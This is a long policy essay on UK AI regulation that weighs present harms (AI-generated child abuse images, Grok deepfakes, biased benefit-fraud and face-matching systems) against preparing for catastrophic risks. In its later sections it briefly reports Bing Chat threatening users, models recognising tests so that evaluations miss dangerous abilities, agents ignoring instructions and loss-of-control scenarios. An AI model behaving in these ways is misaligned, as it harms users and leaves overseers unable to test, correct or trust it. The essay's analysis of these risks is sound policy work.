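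The strongest reason to put present harms first is that regulators can learn sooner whether their rules work. People harmed by an AI system can describe what happened, demand a remedy and report whether it worked, and new cases soon show whether a rule is effective. Nobody can give that feedback on a disaster that may never come, so a rule against one could be useless for years before anyone noticed. The lack of identifiable victims is also used as a moral argument for giving future harms less priority, but that argument is incomplete. Future victims will be just as real, there may be far more of them, and governments already protect people they cannot identify, as when they vaccinate children without knowing which ones would have caught measles.

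### The open letter before Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit, campaigners sent him an open letter. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised it with the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it, including Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

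The letter called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. This criticism combines two complaints. The first is that speculation about catastrophe takes attention and parliamentary time away from remedies people need now. The second is regulatory capture, in which firms steer the regulator that is supposed to control them. The signatories said the summit was neglecting problems such as workers being fired by algorithm, loan applicants being judged by their postcode, and predictive policing, which uses past data to guess where crime will happen or who will commit it. They did not dismiss later dangers, and wrote that dealing with today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

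Kate Bell of the TUC complained that working people were not represented, although employers were already using AI to help decide who gets hired and fired. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale". On the summit's first day, ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called on the government to roll back mass surveillance.

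These groups have since proposed remedies. In April 2024 the TUC published a draft bill that would give workers the right to have a person review high-risk decisions about them, and would require employers to consult staff before introducing the AI systems used to make them. The Open Rights Group has campaigned for a ban on predictive policing and against loosening the rules on automated decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, wants stronger regulators and a legal framework for facial recognition. In 2023 it also recommended that developers of large general-purpose models be required to report to government, so it does not treat addressing present harms and overseeing frontier models as competing causes.

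The groups do not always agree on remedies either. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes platforms responsible for illegal and harmful content. The Open Rights Group regards parts of the act as a threat to privacy and free speech, while child protection charities want it to go further.

### Abuse images

The best-documented harm is AI-generated sexual imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove such material worldwide, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That was 40 per cent more than the total of 4,512 for all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

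The comparison makes the growth look steadier than it was. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos in 2025, a rise of 14 per cent, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the charity found only 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 but 3,440 in 2025. So the number of still images apparently fell by about a third in 2025 as offenders took up video, and then rose sharply. These figures count what analysts found, and one large forum can change them substantially. Even so, the rate in early 2026 is nearly twice that of 2024, and nearly two-thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most severe legal category.

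Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves off the internet, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*.

It was already a crime to make or possess AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not to possess a model tuned to produce them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, made it a crime to adapt, possess or supply such a model in the UK, with a sentence of up to five years in prison, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The act also extends an older ban on manuals for abusers to cover guides to making AI images. The Internet Watch Foundation had found such a guide circulating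 in March 2023, so the law took three years to fully address even an obvious harm that hardly anyone in Parliament would defend.

It is too early to judge the new offence by the IWF's figures. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the act takes effect, while Dave (2026), in *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*, says different parts of the act start on different dates. Either way, the January to June count mostly covers the period before the law could have deterred anyone.

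The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It targets offenders who take an ordinary model and retrain it on abuse images. The act also lets ministers authorise bodies such as the IWF to test models without breaking the law themselves. The IWF wants an AI bill that would make such tests compulsory before a model goes on sale and require safeguards against abuse from the start, because it says Britain "cannot afford to wait until harms have already escalated". The charity has more evidence of present harm than almost anyone in the debate, and it is asking for a rule that would apply before a particular model had hurt a child. Putting present harms first is therefore compatible with precaution, at least where the type of harm is familiar.

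### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok case

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. CyberScoop reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the results "disgusting" and did not rule out banning X from Britain. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted the company on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a platform £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nolan (2026) warned in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* that the case could start a dispute with the United States over free speech.

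By mid-October Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content to move faster. Its staff had also discovered a fault, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that let some accounts see pornography on X without proving their age, and the company fixed it at once. On 20 October Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, nonetheless told MPs that X was an early example of a company that had changed, according to the transcript of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

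Legislation moved faster than enforcement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had criminalised creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, and ministers brought the offence into force soon after the scandal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that creating or sharing intimate images without consent would become a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, meaning platforms would have to act against it proactively. The Crime and Policing Act then banned "nudification" tools and gave platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, people responsible for a failure to comply can be personally liable.

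A ban on nudification tools works best against apps that do nothing else. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so a prosecutor would find it harder to argue that xAI had designed it for nudification. The law has the same weakness here as with abuse images. It punishes misuse and sets deadlines for removing images, but does not require a developer to show beforehand that an image model blocks such requests.

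### Chatbots and children

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act for three kinds of service: those where users share content with one another, search engines, and pornography sites. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web can fall outside all three. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) pointed out these limits in February, during the Grok affair.

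Ministers promised to close the gap. When the Crime and Policing Act passed, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content, which implies a further step. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in April, made it possible to restrict children's access to social media. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected further intervention.

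The evidence that chatbots harm children varies in quality. The IWF has found abuse images linked directly to chatbot platforms, and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes companion sites that offer simulated child characters and advertise on social media. Those are crimes or close to it. Many parents also worry that a child may come to depend on a chatbot for company. In a 2025 survey by the charity Internet Matters, about a third of the children who used chatbots said talking to one was like talking to a friend, but that does not establish how many are harmed. The new rules would do little about such dependence anyway, because a conversation that makes a lonely child lonelier usually contains nothing illegal.

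### Bias in benefits and policing

The harms at the centre of the 2023 letter have had the weakest response. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent claims for universal credit advances. In 2024 its own analysts found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups of claimants, according to documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained under freedom of information law. The analysts had not yet checked for differences by race, sex or religion. The department replied that a member of staff makes every final decision.

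Police forces use face-matching software to search a national database of custody photographs. National Physical Laboratory tests for the Home Office, published in December 2025, found that at one setting the software wrongly proposed a match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people who were not in the database. *The Guardian* reported that month that police chiefs had learned of the bias in 2024 and had raised the threshold for a match. They lowered it within weeks, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm without significant bias, and it opened a consultation on a legal framework for facial recognition.

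Meanwhile Parliament relaxed the law on automated decisions. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation could leave an important decision about a person entirely to a machine only in narrow circumstances. The act lifted most of that restriction, except where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People have a right to know about an automated decision, to contest it and to ask for a human to intervene, but only if the decision was taken without meaningful human involvement. A claimant flagged by the fraud model cannot rely on these safeguards if an official really decides her case, although the flag may be the only reason the official looked at it.

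The missing protections are therefore a duty to test a system like this for bias before using it, and a way for people to find out that they were singled out because of a score. Equality law already forbids discrimination, but people who do not know that a model exists are unlikely to sue.

### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Large AI companies could benefit in several ways from a debate about extinction. Safety rules often have fixed costs. A £5 million licence would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns £10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns £5 million. Officials who want to understand frontier models must also ask the few firms that build them. And a firm that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises that power, and draws attention away from complaints about what the product does now.

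This gives a regulator good reason to be wary of advice from AI companies, but it doesn't show whether the danger exists. Tobacco companies denied a real risk because it suited them, and an AI company could publicise a real risk for the same reason. Companies that want to avoid liability also have an interest in playing the danger down, since they gain when ministers decide that the evidence isn't ready.

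Three years after Bletchley, Britain has no licensing regime for frontier AI and no binding duty to test it, which does not fit the fear that big firms would use licensing to shut out competitors. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers held back because they feared companies would invest elsewhere. If industry did capture policy, it did so mainly by delaying regulation, which helps large firms against campaigners on present harms as much as against those who fear catastrophe. The letter's demand that unions and affected communities take part in policymaking on equal terms makes sense whether firms capture policy through licensing or delay.

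### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial brought the distraction argument to a wide scientific audience by telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors were criticising the tone of the debate, but they were also making an empirical claim, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of it.

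Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' items differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If stories about existential risks distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than those who read nothing.

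The table shows the effect of reading the existential stories, in points on the scale. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a result at least that large if the stories had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
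| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The stories made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven results for immediate harm are also positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. This drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and comes from the only experiment with British participants. It did not recur in the larger American experiment a few weeks later, so chance is a likely explanation, though some doubt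 remains about Britain. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of present problems. Five headlines in one afternoon are also little exposure compared with months of coverage. And in a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about benefit claimants, whereas the existential stories in the experiment displaced nothing.

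More importantly, the experiments measured public concern, and the signatories of the 2023 letter were not complaining about a lack of it. In polling for the IWF in March 2026, 82 per cent of British adults wanted the government to make "uncensored" AI systems safe by design. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Someone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously therefore has a selfish reason to talk about present harms. But the public can care deeply about a problem while the officials who might fix it work on something else.

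### Where ministers' time and money went

Statutes and staff numbers give little support to the distraction claim on child safety and sexual images. They are the best substitutes for a direct comparison of how officials and ministers divided their hours and budgets before and after Bletchley. The Online Safety Act became law four days before the open letter. Since then Parliament has made sexual deepfakes a crime, banned abuse-image generators and nudification tools, and given ministers new powers over children's access to social media. It has passed no act on frontier AI. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom now has 450 people working on online safety who were not there before.

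The campaigners have a better case on biased decisions and treatment at work. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to act on a biased benefit score, was among the regulators short of AI specialists. The government had also set aside far less money for regulators' AI skills than for AISI.

Yet the neglect of bias began before the alarm about extinction. In November 2020 the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended that public bodies be required to be open about algorithms that influence important decisions. No such requirement had become law by the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction became prominent. In 2025 Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions, and ministers defended the change by saying it would help growth and public services.

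A simpler explanation for the difference between the two groups of harms is whom a law would restrict. Abuse images come from criminals, and sexual deepfakes from strangers and foreign platforms, so ministers lose little by acting against them. But the biased benefit score and the face-matching software belong to the state, and a law against either would bind the departments and police forces that rely on them. That is a reason for delay that would remain even if the government stopped discussing extinction.

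## The case for preparing before harm is seen

Parliament could write its law against abuse-image generators with the victims and the offenders' methods already in view. Critics of the 2022 policy paper doubt that lawmakers will always have that advantage. Some dangers from AI, they argue, would be so large or so lasting that a government that waited to see the damage would have little useful left to do. Their argument has four premises:

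1. Some harms are irreversible.
2. Laws and defences against them take years to build.
3. AI may advance faster than governments can legislate.
4. Conclusive evidence of the worst harms comes only with the harms themselves.

Anyone who wants protection against those harms therefore has to do some of the work before they happen. This does not establish how much work is needed, or what kind. A small team of analysts would meet the requirement, and so would a ban on training large models.

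Deaths are irreversible whatever causes them, but AI also creates other risks that are hard to undo. A company can switch off a faulty chatbot, but once it has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it can't get the copies back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can strip the safeguards from such models more easily and run them where nobody is monitoring. The report, the second in a series that began with the Bletchley summit, draws on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. It also covers loss-of-control scenarios, in which there is no clear way to regain control. Most AI harms can be reversed, as when an office repays a benefit that it wrongly stopped, so the argument from irreversibility applies to only a minority of risks.

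Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Lawyers call this mismatch the "pacing problem", a term that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies to AI. A statute is also only part of a defence, because somebody has to hire inspectors, develop tests that measure the right thing and repair the systems an attacker would target. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) points out that leading AI companies also use talk of speed to limit oversight, which is a reason for some caution, but even if they exaggerate, the gap between months and years is wide.

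The fourth premise needs the most care. The AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell defend it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. A clean record is weak evidence against a rare disaster. A shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still survive nine in a row about one time in twenty. For all 24 earlier flights of the shuttle fleet, a 12 per cent chance of failure on each flight gives about the same odds. However, Challenger also shows that the premise is easy to overstate. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and advised against launching in the cold, but managers did not think this evidence was enough. Some evidence can therefore appear before the harm, although indisputable proof tends to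 arrive only with it.

### Early replies to the policy paper

Two days after the paper came out, a legal researcher preferred its approach to the European Union's but worried that it would end in "shutting the stable door after the horse has bolted". The researcher wrote that some AI risks leave very little time to respond.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, sent the government a fuller reply, *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”*. In it, Jess Whittlestone, the centre's head of AI policy, agreed that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and that existing regulators had strengths worth using. But she doubted that the arrangement could keep pace with the technology, and she expected that no regulator would cover some harms, such as those from AI in scientific research that could serve weapons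 as well as medicine. She recommended that a central body monitor AI's progress and the inputs that drive it, that officials explore foresight methods, and that the coming white paper address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products. None of these measures would have restricted a company, and this case for preparation hardly conflicts with the 2022 paper, in which the government had promised to consider horizon scanning.

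The think tank's later requests went further. In its evidence on the 2023 white paper, CLTR proposed a voluntary pilot scheme in which leading laboratories would share information about their computing power and test results, while the government laid the groundwork for regulating frontier models. By February 2024 Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson were calling, in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, for a legal duty on companies to report large training runs and a statutory right for AISI to access their models. "There will never be a perfect time to act," they wrote, and binding measures would probably take several years even if ministers started at once. Whittlestone was then also advising the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology one day a week.

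### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology at Aston University, described the same problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the first half of the problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

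*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma, which are to make rules flexible enough to change as the facts emerge or to try early on to predict the possible futures. Collingridge leaned strongly towards flexibility. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people who cite the dilemma pay little attention to his remedies. For any decision, he asked how soon people would discover that it was wrong and how much it would cost to put right. He therefore favoured small steps, low fixed costs and keeping several technologies available. His advice is awkward for both sides of the British debate, because it is a reason not to let hospitals and banks depend on one company's model and also a reason not to build a large regulator around one forecast.

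History suggests that governments can often soften the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with several decades of environmental and safety regulation. When a new product causes harm in a familiar way, such as through smoke, regulators know roughly what to do, but they often still act late. Industrial countries cleaned up cars only after millions of polluting ones were on the road, which worked because most of the damage stopped when the pollution stopped. According to the article, such late action counts as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving".

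Aviation and nuclear power raised concerns closer to those about AI. Engineers could not predict every way a reactor might fail. But the operators were few and technically competent, and everyone dreaded an accident, so they added many layers of protection without knowing which ones they would need. Frontier AI is similar in one respect, because only a handful of companies train the leading models. It is less similar once a model reaches millions of users, and people disagree about how much there is to fear. The article also describes AI as a technology so diffuse that laws aimed at it easily cover too much or too little.

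### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the usual form of the precautionary principle, and it leaves open which measures are worth taking. A stronger version requires innovators to prove that a product is safe before they proceed. Hardly any new technology could meet that standard, and opponents of precaution usually have this version in mind.

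Britain has its own definition of precaution, which a group of government risk specialists published in 2002 after the scares over mad cow disease and genetically modified food. Carnegie UK, the foundation that developed the idea of a duty of care behind the Online Safety Act, revived it in its *Response to AI Strategy White Paper* (2023). Under this definition, precaution applies when there is "good reason to believe" that harmful effects may occur and scientists are too uncertain about the consequences or their likelihood to assess the risk with confidence. The activity may then go ahead "at risk", without waiting for certainty, while regulators deal with the possible harm.

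The first condition excludes dangers that somebody has merely imagined, and the second excludes those that officials can already measure, for which ordinary proportionality is enough. The 2022 paper did not define the category of risks that remains. Deciding whether a given AI risk belongs in it still takes judgment, but that judgment depends on the reasons for concern rather than on whether anyone has been hurt.

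Carnegie UK also pointed to an existing precautionary duty. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to do the testing needed to ensure it is safe. In 2018 the government confirmed, in answer to a peer's question, that this applies to AI and machine-learning software. For half a century, then, British law has required suppliers to test products before they injure a worker. But the duty would do little to stop someone who downloads a model at home to design a pathogen.

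The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators give special weight to the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to a danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. This conclusion is premature, because attention to the worst case helps only if people agree which policy makes it more likely. Someone who fears a hostile state's AI more than a British or American company's could use the same principle to oppose any rule that slowed the companies down.

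### What a high bar for evidence leaves out

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition of their *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts thought the severe risks were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within a few years. Kapoor, who was in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Narayanan, who was one of its senior advisers, seem to disagree with Bengio and colleagues less about the dilemma than about how to respond to it.

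Tests help, but developers cannot yet quantify the risk that a model will behave in a particular harmful way, as engineers can for the failure of an aircraft part. By early 2026, models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so the companies released them with extra safeguards, even though no such attack had taken place.

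Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that the evidence on AI risks is skewed as well as thin. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in February 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers prefer to study what they can measure, and crude prejudice in a chatbot's answers is easier to measure than a change in society. Most computer science professors in one sample had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. If a government acts only on the existing evidence, its decisions will reflect all these biases.

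*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also compares the demand for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. It quotes a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and sets this beside very similar sentences about AI from 2024. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does little to show that the AI risks are real. By 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence that linked smoking to large numbers of deaths, and there is no comparable evidence for an AI catastrophe.

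The ozone layer, which the three researchers mention in passing, is a better parallel. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Officials had acted on a prediction that proved correct, but it was supported by laboratory chemistry, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for spray cans. No theory of how people might lose control of AI is nearly as well established as that chemistry.

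### When preparation pays

The break-even calculation used to argue for waiting can just as easily support preparation. A measure pays for itself if the annual probability of the disaster is higher than C ÷ (r × L), where C is the measure's annual cost, r is the fraction of the risk it removes and L is the loss from the disaster.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real AI risk. Suppose a measure costs £50 million a year and would cut the loss from a £10 billion disaster by 10 per cent. It would save £1 billion if the disaster happened, so it breaks even at an annual probability of 5 per cent. For a £100 billion loss, with the same cost and percentage cut, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. A loss of that size is possible, since the government's response to Covid-19 cost more than £300 billion.

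This calculation compares acting now with never acting, which is unfair to those who would wait. A government can also watch for a warning and then adopt the same measure. If the warning comes in time, the government has saved years of expense and lost nothing. Acting early is worth the money only in cases where the warning would have come too late. If s is the share of such cases, the threshold rises to C ÷ (s × r × L).

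| Loss | Warning always too late | Too late half the time | Too late one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| £100 billion | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

Two people can agree about how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is, but disagree about whether to prepare now, because one of them expects a warning in time to act.

Waiting to act is safe only if warning time exceeds response time. Warning time runs from the first good evidence of a danger to the harm. Response time runs from the decision to act until effective rules or defences are in place. In practice, the warning must also be long enough to cover the time people spend arguing about whether the evidence is good enough.

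If there are three years of warning, but agreeing to act takes a year and the response takes another four, protection arrives two years after the harm. If officials had already drafted the bill, trained the inspectors and tried out the tests, the response might take only one year, and the defences would be ready a year before the harm. Monitoring also helps, by producing the first good evidence sooner. Where there is almost no warning, as may be the case with a biological attack, neither this preparation nor monitoring is enough, and the defences themselves have to be in place beforehand.

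### Pascal's mugging and other objections

A weakness of the break-even formula is that the threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows. If human extinction is valued at £1,000 trillion, the same £50 million measure is worth its cost when the annual probability is above one in two million, which nobody can distinguish from zero. Whoever imagines the largest disaster can then claim the largest budget. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

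Part of the answer is the British definition of 2002, which requires a good reason to believe in the harm. Estimating r also requires evidence. If nobody understands a danger, nobody can say whether a measure makes it smaller or larger, and multiplying a huge L by an unknown r does not help anyone decide what to do. The argument for preparation also works for a 1 per cent chance of a £100 billion loss, which people can at least discuss, so it does not depend on the risk of extinction.

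Physicists have faced an extreme version of this problem. Before new particle accelerators opened near New York and Geneva, a few experts thought the risk that collisions would destroy the Earth deserved serious assessment, while others called it remote or impossible. The laboratories had the risk assessed and then went ahead. This was sensible, because an inquiry took little effort and the possible harm had no upper limit. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the world's survival does not prove the assessment was sound, since people may have been lucky.

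Critics also complain that the warnings cannot be refuted. A forecast that AI may one day cause a catastrophe is consistent with every year in which none occurs. Supporters of preparation can respond by making narrower, dated claims, such as that a model will be able to guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure by a certain year. Some companies already make "if-then" commitments, in which a stated test result triggers a stated safeguard. A government could do the same, and could also say which results would lead it to drop a measure.

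This reply only partly succeeds. Some models can recognise tests, so a clean result is less reassuring than it used to be, and a worried analyst may have good reason to discount it. But an analyst who treats every bad result as evidence of danger and every good one as possible deceit has again made the claim impossible to refute. Reports of incidents in ordinary use would help, since they do not depend on how a model behaves in a test. The sceptic has a similar difficulty, because the absence of a catastrophe so far does not rule out a serious danger.

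The state may also prepare for the wrong thing. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that, before Covid-19, the UK had prepared for an influenza pandemic. Rules for AI may have a similar problem. Several governments use the computing power used to train a model to decide which developers must follow stricter rules. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have since learned to improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer, so a threshold for training may miss some of the systems that matter.

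Collingridge described a subtler mistake, the "hedging circle". Energy planners forecast high demand and built power stations just in case. Consumers got used to the extra supply, and their higher consumption then seemed to confirm the forecast. Something similar could happen to a safety institute whose budget depends on the dangers it finds. Precaution against one risk can also increase another. For example, a country that chose coal for fear of nuclear reactors would have made itself less safe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, more than three times the total deaths projected from Chernobyl.

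The best protection against this kind of error is to favour measures that help in any future, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Thresholds can also lapse on a set date unless ministers renew them. Some error will remain, because a government has limited money and attention, and if it spreads them across every risk it may not prepare well enough for any of them.

Early rules may also entrench the large firms that can afford to comply. Whittlestone and colleagues accept that this concern is legitimate, especially for rules on how companies release their models, and they wanted the department to work through the trade-off with the Competition and Markets Authority. The problem is smaller for duties to keep records and report. Casper and his co-authors note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to carry out risk assessments, so a legal duty to do so would add little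 to their costs.

They also call the downside of some extra paperwork "practically negligible", which is too confident. Governments have required assessments of new technology before, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, these often degraded into largely procedural requirements. Reports cost money and give false comfort if no qualified official reads them.

### Preparation and restriction

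All four objections are much stronger against a ban than against a duty to report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* bases its proposals on this distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Not knowing enough about a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner because they produce information.

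The three researchers list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and prompt incident reporting. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with nine of these in full and Britain with one, its AI institute.

Their distinction between process and substance does not quite separate light burdens from heavy ones. A compulsory test before release is a process rule, but it can keep a product off the market for months if the company has to wait for a regulator's approval. It is more useful to ask how much of a burden a measure would impose if the danger never appeared, and how easily a government could undo it.

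| Measure | Cost if the danger never appears | How easy is it to undo? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI progress and drafting a bill in advance | Officials' time | Very easy |
| Compulsory incident reports, and access to models for AISI | Paperwork, and some risk to trade secrets | Easy |
| Standby powers that ministers can use only after a defined warning | Little, unless ministers misuse them | Fairly easy |
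| Official approval before release | Later products and fewer small competitors | Harder, because firms that have adapted may defend the rule |
| A cap or ban on training large models | Lost benefits, possibly very large | Easy on paper, but companies and skills may not come back |

The measures in the first two rows need only a good reason to believe a danger exists. On their own they could still fail against a fast-moving danger, because a government that had monitored well but had no powers would see the harm coming and be unable to stop it. Standby powers would let the government respond faster without burdening anyone in the meantime, but Parliament would have to decide in advance what counts as a warning. Ministers had not decided this when they accepted in February 2024 that binding rules might one day be necessary. Whittlestone and colleagues complained that the conditions for legislation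 were so broad that the government had "no clear target".

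## The case for doing both, and what horizon scanning can do

If companies had a duty to report AI incidents, regulators would learn of unfair benefit scores as well as agents that ignored their instructions. A regulator who can find bias in a model also has some of the skills needed to find dangerous knowledge in it. Because of overlaps like these, some researchers argue that governments do not have to choose between addressing present harms and long-term risks. They are mostly right about measures that produce information. Their argument is weaker where the two aims need the same money or parliamentary time, or require opposite rules.

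### Agreeing on what to do but not why

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the effects of AI at Cambridge, made this argument in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They described "two seemingly separate communities", one concerned with immediate or imminent problems and the other with less certain ones further off, and called the division a mistake. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) questioned whether the division was really about time. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe how advanced an AI system is, how far off its effects are, and how certain or extreme those effects are. Whittlestone later led AI policy at CLTR.

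Their most useful step was to separate how new a technology is from when its harm occurs. Ordinary systems already in use can do damage that lasts for generations. For instance, years of unfair automated decisions might make inequality irreversible, and firms that collect ever more data might change what people expect of privacy. The 2022 policy paper has no obvious place for such harm. A regulator can observe each unfair decision but still has to infer the lasting damage from thousands of them.

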